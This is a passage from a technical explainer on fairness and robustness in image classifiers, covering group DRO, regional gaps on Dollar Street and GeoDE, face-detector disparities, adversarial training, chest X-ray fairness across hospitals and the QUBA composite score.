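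Higher accuracy did not always come with larger differences between groups. On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B had the lowest overall equal error rate, 5.1%, and its false match rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points at the corresponding threshold. However, none of the models is nearly as accurate as dedicated software. Racial Faces in-the-Wild has 3,000 pairs of strangers per group, which is too few to measure a false match rate of 0.003%, the level at which NIST compares dedicated algorithms.

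## How groups fare when conditions change

A classifier can treat groups equally on one set of images and unequally on another. Researchers test for this by changing the background, the country, the picture quality, the training method or the hospital, and scoring each group separately. In a large study of chest X-rays, models that were more accurate on their original data were also more accurate on data from other hospitals. Fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 comparisons, models with smaller gaps between groups on the original data tended to have larger gaps on data from the other hospitals. A fairness result from one setting therefore needs to be tested in another before anyone relies on it there.

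### Birds on the wrong background

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the predefined group of images it classifies least accurately. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test for studying it called Waterbirds, in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs that have been given new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a misleading cue. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

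The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images but 60.0% on its worst group. Such a failure barely lowers the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images.

Sagawa and colleagues calculated this average for the training set's mix of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the test images have a different mix. Simply counting correctly classified test images will therefore give a different average for the same model, but worst-group accuracy does not depend on the mix.

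The same problem arises with photographs of people. Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. The classifier was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on the group where it performed worst.

### How group DRO changes the objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ training images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of the worst group:

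$$\text{Ordinary: }\;\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) \qquad\quad \text{Group DRO: }\;\min_\theta\,\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal values, $\ell$ is the loss on one image, and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a group of 990 images and 2.0 on a group of ten, while another has a loss of 0.2 on both. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower (0.119 versus 0.2), while group DRO selects the second because its highest group loss is lower (0.2 versus 2.0).

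No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group alone. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in the proportions, even a test set of only waterbirds on land. It does not guarantee a low loss on birds in fog, because fog is not one of the groups.

The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that the group's images influence the model more. This adds less than 5% to the running time, but someone must first label every training image with its group.

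Group DRO alone left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on CelebA but raised it to 76.9% on Waterbirds. Like other fairness methods, it has little to correct when a network fits its training images almost perfectly.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training images perfectly. On Waterbirds, they made the usual penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong. Ordinary training then misclassified most of the rare group, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. They also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with a tuned constant $C$. The term is ten times as large for a group with a hundredth of the images, so training puts more emphasis on small groups, which models tend to memorise. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

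The next table shows the results after a wider search for the best settings. "Equal sampling" is a simpler method that draws training images from every group equally often.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Equal sampling | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
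| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, equal sampling and group DRO both lose two to four points of average accuracy but gain at least 24 points on the worst group. Most of that gain comes from emphasizing rare groups, which both methods do. Group DRO beats equal sampling by a further 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, or about 2 and 1.5 standard errors respectively. The case for group DRO is stronger on a task that uses sentences instead of images, where equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training and group DRO did 11 points better.

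Later research also supported simple methods. In 2022 Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported that balancing the training data gives competitive worst-group accuracy. That year Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that retraining only a network's last layer can overcome misleading cues. If so, the network has already learned to recognise the bird but gives too much weight to the background.

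### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Waterbirds is artificial, but the background of a real photograph can also vary with country and family income. A toothbrush usually appears in a bathroom, for example, but some homes don't have one. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items from 264 homes in 54 countries. The collection records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

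Five of the six systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a ResNet-101 trained on public data. Human annotators decided whether any of a system's first five labels matched the object. All six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on items from homes with incomes under $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes over $3,500. Average accuracy was about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Microsoft's service, for example, labelled soap from a home in Nepal as food, cheese and bread.

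DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. Popular training datasets contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Their makers also searched the web in English, and the language of a search affects which pictures it finds. For example, searching Flickr for "wedding" in Hindi returns different scenes than searching in English.

Some of the gap may come from Dollar Street's labels. The collection sometimes names an object by its purpose, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show a pot that keeps food cool. A classifier that correctly answers "pot" is then marked wrong, and this happens more often with pictures from poorer homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses the problem by giving each picture two descriptions. A straw mat originally labelled "bed" is described as both "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping". The human annotators in the 2019 study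 may have accepted some answers like "pot", but the annotators were all in the United States, which could have introduced another bias.

### Whether better ImageNet scores close the regional gap

In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) compared 98 models, from early networks to vision-language models trained on two billion images. They tested the models on Dollar Street and GeoDE, a newer collection of 61,000 household photographs from six regions. For each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, models gained 1.18 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The Dollar Street results lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.93), so models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on Dollar Street too, but by only about half as much.

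On Dollar Street, accuracy on pictures from Europe rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on pictures from Africa. The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, but the weakest models were poor everywhere, and a model with very low accuracy cannot have a large gap in percentage points. ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. There is therefore strong evidence that progress has failed to close the gap, but "tripled" exaggerates how much it has widened in recent models.

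On GeoDE, the regional gap did not widen. Accuracy rose at similar rates across regions, and better ImageNet scores did not predict a smaller gap. ResNets averaged a gap of 5.0 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 6.5. Estimates of how large the regional gap is, and whether it is growing, can therefore differ between two collections of household objects.

An earlier version of the paper, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), tests whether robustness training helps. Each model in the table is a ResNet-50, and the gaps are between the best and worst regions.

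| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Dollar Street gap (points) | GeoDE gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Less reliance on texture | 76.7 | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| CutMix (blends pairs of images) | 78.6 | 16.1 | 4.4 |

Only AugMix narrowed both gaps, though differences of a point or two between single models could be chance. DeepAugment with AugMix, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet-C, closed only about a tenth of the Dollar Street gap. Training a model to handle corrupted images evidently does little to help it recognize household items, such as soap, in countries like Nepal.

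Retraining the last layer on more representative pictures worked much better. Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on part of Dollar Street. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The rest of the network stayed the same, so its features must already have distinguished most of these objects. Much of the original error probably came from how the last layer turned those features into labels.

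The retrained model had an advantage on Dollar Street because it had learned from pictures in the same collection. GeoDE is a fairer test because none of the new training pictures came from it. Accuracy on GeoDE rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap shrank from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

### Face detectors on degraded photographs

Blur and noise can also affect groups differently. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to 66,662 photographs of people, for a total of more than five million images. The photographs came from the Adience, Casual Conversations, UTKFace and MIAP collections. They tested commercial face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic ones.

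A face detector draws a box around each face. None of the collections had a complete set of correct boxes, so Dooley and colleagues compared each detector's boxes on the degraded picture with its boxes on the clean one. Their score, average precision, is high when the two sets of boxes overlap closely.

The comparison between groups uses odds ratios. If the score is 0.90 for middle-aged people and 0.85 for older people, the odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9 and 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7, so the ratio is about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that corruption changed the detector's output more for older people.

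| Characteristic | Result |
|---|---|
| Age | The oldest group did worst for every detector in every collection with age results |
| Gender presentation | Masculine-presenting people did worse in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and collection, feminine-presenting people in four |
| Skin type | Darker-skinned people did worse with all six detectors, in the one collection with skin-type labels |
| Lighting | People in dim light did worse with five of the six detectors, in the same collection |

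The gender result is the opposite of what Gender Shades found, but that audit tested gender labeling, not face detection. Dooley and colleagues suspect that hair might change how large a head appears, but they had no data to test this. The difference between skin types fell to zero in dim light, so an audit of only dimly lit pictures would have missed it.

Commercial detectors scored higher overall than academic ones, but their gaps between groups were not consistently smaller. The academic developers had not tried to reduce such gaps, so Dooley and colleagues conclude that any money the companies spent on this problem had generally not helped.

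The scoring method measures stability rather than accuracy, much like the flip probability in ImageNet-P. A detector that misses the same face in both the clean and the corrupted picture is not penalised. If detectors miss darker-skinned people more often in clean pictures, the score could understate how poorly they work for that group. The score can also penalise correct answers. Zoom blur and elastic distortion, which were among the hardest corruptions in the test, may enlarge or shift the face itself, and a good detector should then move its box.

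A statistically significant gap can still be tiny, because a test with millions of images can detect very small differences. The score also requires precise boxes. In FACET, the gap between skin tones was much smaller under a looser overlap requirement, so some of the differences here may come from where detectors draw the box rather than whether they find the person. The age and skin-type results are still worth taking seriously, because the gaps were in the same direction for every detector.

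### Adversarial training and the hardest classes

The choice of training method can change which images a classifier fails on. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. The adversarial attacks used the standard perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Error rate (%) | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
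|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, ordinary training | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Clean images, adversarial training | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Under attack, ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 82.7 | 66.4 | 40.8 | 34.3 |

Adversarial training raised the clean error by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars, yet it protected cars far better against adversarial attacks. The clean error roughly tripled for both classes, but the difference in points matters more to someone using the classifier because it determines how many more pictures of each class the model gets wrong.

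To find out whether the wider gap simply follows from lower average accuracy, Xu and colleagues analysed a task with two classes whose features follow bell curves, one wider than the other. The wider class is harder because more of its members lie near the other class. They proved that the linear classifier that performs best under attack makes more errors on clean data from the hard class than an ordinary one does, and fewer on clean data from the easy class.

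Suppose the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. The classifier separates them with a cut-off, and an attacker can move any image by 1 towards the other class.

| | Best cut-off without attacks (−0.34) | Best cut-off under attack (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, easy class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
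| Clean error, hard class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Error under attack, easy class | 25% | 11% |
| Error under attack, hard class | 25% | 35% |
| Average error under attack | 25% | 23% |

The attacker pushes the two classes closer together. The easy class is more tightly packed near the boundary, so moving the boundary away from that class prevents more errors than it causes. Average accuracy under attack rises by two points, while accuracy on the hard class falls by ten. In CIFAR-10, however, clean errors also rose for cars and ships, so this mechanism can explain only part of the result.

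*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found performance gaps between classes across many datasets, network designs and training settings, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. Classes that share features, such as cats and dogs, were easier to confuse. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training reduced overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists newer approaches, including methods that adjust the attack strength for each class.

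Xu and colleagues suggest that a robustly trained face recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others. That is plausible if one group's faces are harder for the system to tell apart, but the results above don't measure fairness to people, because CIFAR-10 contains none.

### Random crops and ambiguous labels

Even a routine training method can lower accuracy on some classes. Most developers train classifiers on random crops, which can contain as little as 8% of a picture, enlarged to full size. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 20 times at each of several cropping strengths. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered it from 68% to 46% on the class "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

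Training a model on random crops can lower its accuracy on some classes even after it is adapted to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues reused the trained networks to classify 10,000 kinds of plants and animals, retraining only the last layer. Accuracy on one class was 70% when the original training had not included random crops and 30% when it had.

These are extreme cases from long lists of classes. With ResNet-50, a statistical test at 99% confidence found that cropping lowered accuracy for 2.6% of ImageNet classes, more than the 1% or less that chance alone should produce. The figure was 0.7% for a small vision transformer and 0.0% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, so there is little sign of widespread harm in those newer designs. The earlier *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that cropping hurt 12.3% of classes in an average comparison of two training runs, but it hurt only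 17 of the 1,000 classes in more than 70% of the comparisons.

Much of the remaining harm comes from ImageNet's labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) scored similar models on labels collected by Beyer and colleagues that allow several correct answers per image. For the 50 worst-affected classes, accuracy fell by 5 points on the original labels but only 1 point on the new ones. On the new labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping. The model had switched to another label that human raters also accepted.

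With the new labels, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. Kirichenko and colleagues trace many of the other losses to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel but still have the label "car". The model then learns to predict "car" for images of wheels, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls.

Balestriero and colleagues had earlier turned off cropping for the classes it hurt, but this failed because it left the misleading pictures of cars in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping of the classes that attracted wrong answers, and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5 points. An auditor who looked only at "wheel", the class with falling accuracy, would have tried to fix that class and missed the problem in "car".

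### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

A hospital may buy a classifier that its developer tested for fairness on other patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results hold elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the demographic characteristic, the training method, its settings and the random seed. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

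The measure of unfairness was the gap between groups in underdiagnosis, which is the share of sick patients whom a model wrongly calls healthy or whose disease it misses. This measure corresponds to equal opportunity, a standard fairness criterion. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Fairness methods worked well on the Boston data. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and DANN both closed that gap with little loss of overall performance. DANN trains a model so that a second network cannot work out a patient's group from the first model's internal values. However, models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, meaning that a predicted risk of 30% was less equally reliable across groups. Some conflict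 between equal error rates and equal calibration is unavoidable when groups have different rates of disease.

Models that performed better overall in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, a pattern called accuracy on the line. For fairness, the correlation between Boston and other sites ranged from almost perfect to negative. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's gap across age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of disease and characteristic had a negative correlation, and three more had a positive one below 0.5.

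A gap changes when the new conditions affect one group more than another. For two groups A and B,

$$\text{new gap}=\text{old gap}+(\text{change in A's error})-(\text{change in B's error})$$

One model trained on the California data had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. The original test could not have predicted this gap, because similar rates on one dataset don't show how much each group's rate will change on another.

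Some of the change may come from differences in labeling rather than in patients. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* points out that the California collection and one of the Maryland ones, which researchers often use together, defined and applied their disease labels separately. The evidence on race is also more limited than one might expect from the number of models, because only the Boston and California collections record race.

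### Choosing a model by what it encodes

Developers often have to choose a model without any images from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues tested several rules for making this choice. For each model, they froze the part that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, sex or race from those numbers. The better this second classifier did, the more demographic information the model encoded.

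Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps on the Boston data, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases the paper reports. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the Boston data. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes this information, did best on outside data.

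One possible reason is that a model can use a patient's group as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among older patients at one hospital, guessing the diagnosis from age helps there but fails at hospitals where the pattern is different. A model that cannot easily recover a patient's age is less able to do this.

Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the difference between the two selection rules, which overstates the strength of the evidence. They apparently calculated it by comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each rule. Researchers can generate as many resampled averages as they want, and the p-value is tiny mostly because these researchers generated so many. There were only 42 tests, and many of them shared the same patients.

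In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If a model's internal values are completely unrelated to age, it must flag the same share of young and old patients, a condition called demographic parity. This is a poor goal for a disease that is more common in old age. A model might also encode age without using it in its diagnosis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Yang and colleagues' result supports a rule of thumb for when outside data are missing better than it supports a definition of fairness.

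Measuring how much demographic information a model encodes is also difficult. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) removed all the demographic information that a linear classifier could find in a chest X-ray model's output, but more flexible classifiers could still recover some demographic information. Yang and colleagues used a linear classifier, so the models that scored lowest for demographic encoding may encode more than their scores suggest.

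A model can also be unfair in the same way across hospitals. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a leading vision-language model on five chest X-ray collections from several countries and found that it consistently underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients. The gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. A model trained on varied data may therefore avoid the instability that Yang and colleagues found and still be unfair at every hospital.

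Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test medical AI on outside data. They recommended that hospitals monitor a model's results for each group for as long as they use it. Detecting a small difference between groups takes many patients. If a model misses about 20% of sick men and 23% of sick women, a hospital would need around 2,900 sick patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

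## Combining many measurements in one comparison

A classifier can do well in one robustness or fairness test and badly in another, so a buyer with all the results still has to decide which model is better overall. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measures nine properties of 326 ImageNet models and combines them into a single score. Most of the properties improve together, but some of the largest contrasts in the study probably come from measurement errors. The score also depends heavily on each property's weight, and a model can earn a high total while doing very badly on one property.

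### Nine measurements for each model

| Dimension | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under two gradient attacks with a budget of 8/255, divided by clean accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by clean accuracy |
| Robustness to other domains | Accuracy on art, sketches, restyled photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes, divided by clean accuracy |
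| Calibration error | Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| Class balance | How evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the 1,000 classes |
| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when a background from a random class replaces one from the right class |
| Shape bias | Share of answers that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests another class |
| Parameters | Number of internal values in the model |

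A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the images for which it states 80% confidence. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the predictions into 15 ranges of confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|A_b-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in range $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $A_b$ is the accuracy in range $b$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence in that range. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right. It makes another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 50% of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

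Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ECE and a second measure, which makes the same comparison for each class separately. The second measure is very small because, for most images, the probability of any particular class is close to zero. The combined figure averages 0.0045 over the collection, while the ECE of an ordinary ResNet-152 is 0.05. The combined figure therefore does not mean that confidence is off by less than half a percentage point.

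Class balance is

$$\sqrt{(1-\sigma_{\text{acc}})(1-\sigma_{\text{conf}})}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ is the standard deviation of the 1,000 class accuracies and $\sigma_{\text{conf}}$ is that of the average confidence in the right label for each class. If a model is 90% accurate on half of the classes and 70% on the rest, the first factor is 0.90. A model that is 5% accurate on every class gets a perfect 1.

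### How training methods differ

To compare training methods, Hesse and colleagues matched models of the same or a similar design. Each cell in the table gives the average for ordinary supervised models, then the average for models trained with the alternative method. The values in the three robustness columns are relative to clean accuracy.

| Alternative | Accuracy | Adversarial | Corruptions | Other domains | Calibration error | Class balance |
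|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (11 models) | 0.82, 0.74 | 0.12, 0.52 | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.0056, 0.0068 | 0.80, 0.78 |
| Self-supervised start, then full training on ImageNet (25) | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.58, 0.73 | 0.0034, 0.0045 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Vision-language models (24) | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.18, 0.10 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.56, 1.00 | 0.0044, 0.0337 | 0.79, 0.90 |
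| A1 training recipe (19) | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.12, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.06 | 0.52, 0.31 | 0.0044, 0.0030 | 0.78, 0.75 |

Self-supervised models first learn from images without labels. When developers trained the whole network on ImageNet afterwards, the models improved on every measure in the table except calibration. Hesse and colleagues think the larger image collections used in the first stage are probably part of the reason. Training only the last layer gave much weaker results, with an average accuracy of 0.75.

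Dividing a model's accuracy on other domains by its clean accuracy can make a weaker model look more robust. ResNet-50 correctly labels about 38% of images from other domains and AlexNet about 32%, yet AlexNet has the higher ratio (57% versus 50%) because its clean accuracy is only 57%, compared with 76% for ResNet-50.

The score of 1.00 for vision-language models does not mean that drawings are as easy for them as photographs. Most of the tests in this dimension have far fewer than 1,000 classes, which makes guessing easier, and some models score above 1. Vision-language models still lead in absolute accuracy on other domains, taking 14 of the top 15 places, with a best score of 0.87 compared with 0.79 for the best other model. Hesse and colleagues suggest that language contributes something beyond the amount of data, but their comparison can't establish this because web collections with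 captions may also contain more drawings.

### A collapse that another study did not find

A1 is a recipe that trains a model for 600 passes through ImageNet with strong augmentation and modern optimisation. According to the table, it does not reduce accuracy on clean images but eliminates nearly all accuracy on corrupted ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that A1 moves the boundaries between classes further from the training images, which helps against attacks, but overfits the model to ImageNet.

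Other measurements contradict this. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 50.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 trained with A1, compared with 41.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The figures from Hesse and colleagues imply about 4% for the same design and recipe. Long training cannot be the cause either, since the related A3 recipe uses only 100 passes and shows the same drop, to 0.04.

Some models trained in other ways also score close to zero. A mid-sized RegNet has a relative accuracy of 0.02 on corrupted images, while a smaller version has 0.52 and a larger one 0.60. CLIP's ResNet-101 scores 0.04 and its ResNet-50 scores 0.45. These isolated failures within model families look more like the result of a mistake in preparing the test images for certain models than an effect of training. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that researchers often prepare test images inconsistently.

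The apparent gain against attacks is also doubtful. Under the stronger AutoAttack, Hesse and colleagues measured a relative accuracy of 0.05 for A1, 0.03 for ordinary training and 0.68 for adversarially trained models. The adversarially trained models had scored lower, at 0.52, under the simpler attacks, so the two tests evidently used different attack budgets, but a truly robust model should have scored well above ordinary training in both.

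The same fault may also explain the study's conclusion that semi-supervised training, which uses both labelled and unlabelled images, harms corruption robustness. The average robustness score fell from 0.58 to 0.45, but three of the 13 semi-supervised models scored between 0.05 and 0.07.

### Flat probabilities in vision-language models

Vision-language models have by far the best class balance in the table and the worst calibration. Both results could have the same cause. Suppose a model ranks the 1,000 classes well but gives each of them a probability of about 0.1%. If it is right on 82% of images, its ECE is about 0.82. The second calibration measure divides the images into 15 ranges of about 3,333 for each class. The top range could contain all 50 images of that class, which would be 1.5% of the range, so the gap from the predicted 0.1% would be 1.4 percentage points. The other 14 ranges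 would contain none, so the gap in each would be 0.1 points. The average gap is then about 0.0019, and the geometric mean of this and the ECE is 0.039.

The largest SigLIP 2 model in the study has an accuracy of 0.82 and a published calibration error of 0.0389. Several other vision-language models fit the calculation almost as well. These models normally multiply their similarity scores by a learned constant before turning them into probabilities, and leaving out that step would flatten the probabilities in this way. CLIP-L/14, one of the original CLIP models, doesn't fit the pattern; its calibration error is 0.0110.

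Flat probabilities also raise class balance, because a model that is equally unsure about everything has nearly the same confidence for every class. The second factor in the formula is then almost 1, so an average class balance of 0.90 implies a first factor of about 0.81. That is close to the 0.79 that ordinary models get on both factors together, so there is little evidence that vision-language models spread their accuracy more evenly across classes than ordinary models do.

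Even a sound measurement of class balance would not show whether a model is fair to people. ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects, and a model could recognise all of them equally well while making most of its mistakes on photographs from poor homes. Hesse and colleagues call their measure a simplified notion of fairness and concede that it may not reflect real-world concerns. CLIP has a high class balance, but in OpenAI's test it labelled Black people as animals more often than people in other groups.

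### Which dimensions improve together

Hesse and colleagues calculated rank correlations across all 326 models. More accurate models tended to have better object focus (0.72), corruption robustness (0.62) and class balance (0.53). Corruption robustness and robustness to other domains had a correlation of 0.80. From these results, they concluded that there are few trade-offs between the dimensions and that one model can do well on most of them.

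Adversarial robustness was the main exception among the robustness measures. Its correlations with corruption robustness (0.01) and with robustness to other domains (−0.08) were not statistically significant. These figures may be unreliable because 57 of the models used A1 or one of its two variants, which makes both their high scores against attacks and their low scores on corruptions doubtful. Adversarial and corruption robustness were negatively correlated among convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, the group that includes all 57 models.

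Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a positive correlation of 0.44, which Hesse and colleagues treat as evidence against a conflict between the two. But better designs and more data can improve both, which would produce a positive correlation even if making any particular model more robust lowered its accuracy. The 11 matched pairs are better evidence of whether it does, and in those pairs adversarial training lowered accuracy by eight points.

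Higher calibration error went with better class balance (0.49), which is what one would expect if low confidence raises the class balance score.

### The QUBA score

The nine dimensions have different scales, so a plain average would be meaningless. Hesse and colleagues first express each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model, and then take a weighted mean. They call the result QUBA, for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy:

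$$\mathrm{QUBA}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i z_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i},\qquad z_i=\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's result on dimension $i$, $w_i$ is the weight, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the collection, excluding the top and bottom 10% of models. For calibration error and the number of parameters, where lower is better, $z_i$ changes sign. The three robustness measures have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, and the other four dimensions have 1 each.

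The next table works out the score for two well-known models from the study's rounded figures.

| Dimension | Weight | ResNet-50 | CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1/3 | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| Corruption robustness | 1/3 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Other domains | 1/3 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| Calibration | 1 | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| Class balance | 1 | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| Object focus | 1/2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
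| Shape bias | 1/2 | −1.1 | 3.6 |
| Parameters | 1 | 0.7 | −8.7 |
| **QUBA, default weights** | | **−0.41** | **−0.51** |
| **QUBA, parameters ignored** | | **−0.64** | **1.12** |

With the default weights, ResNet-50 is slightly ahead of CLIP-L/14. The published scores, based on unrounded figures, are −0.31 for ResNet-50 (214th place) and −0.65 for CLIP-L/14 (243rd place). ResNet-50 leads because it has 25 million parameters and CLIP-L/14 has 427 million, a difference that outweighs all the others. Lowering the weight on size from 1 to about 0.8 would make the two models equal. If a user with plenty of computing power gives size no weight, CLIP-L/14 is far ahead.

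EVA02-B/14, a smaller model from the same family as the leader on ordinary ImageNet accuracy, has the best QUBA score, 1.08. Hiera-B-Plus is second with 1.03, although its calibration is about three standard deviations worse than average. Its class balance is 7.5 standard deviations above average and contributes more to the total than all the other dimensions combined. A weighted mean always allows a strong result on one dimension to offset a weak result on another. This makes sense for a developer who would accept a slightly less accurate model to save memory, but good class balance does not help a doctor who relies on a model's confidence estimates.

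Hesse and colleagues tested the score's stability by recalculating the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the ranking depends little on which models are used to calculate those values, but the check doesn't cover the weights or the underlying measurements.

Changing one measurement can replace all the top-ranked models. Under AutoAttack, nearly every ordinary model fails, and the standard deviation for adversarial robustness falls from 0.11 to 0.03. Adversarially trained models are then more than 20 standard deviations above average and take the top five places. Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack does not suit their benchmark. The result is at least as much a problem for the score, because a standard deviation measures how much the models in a collection differ, which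 need not match how much those differences matter to users.

### Other ways to compare models

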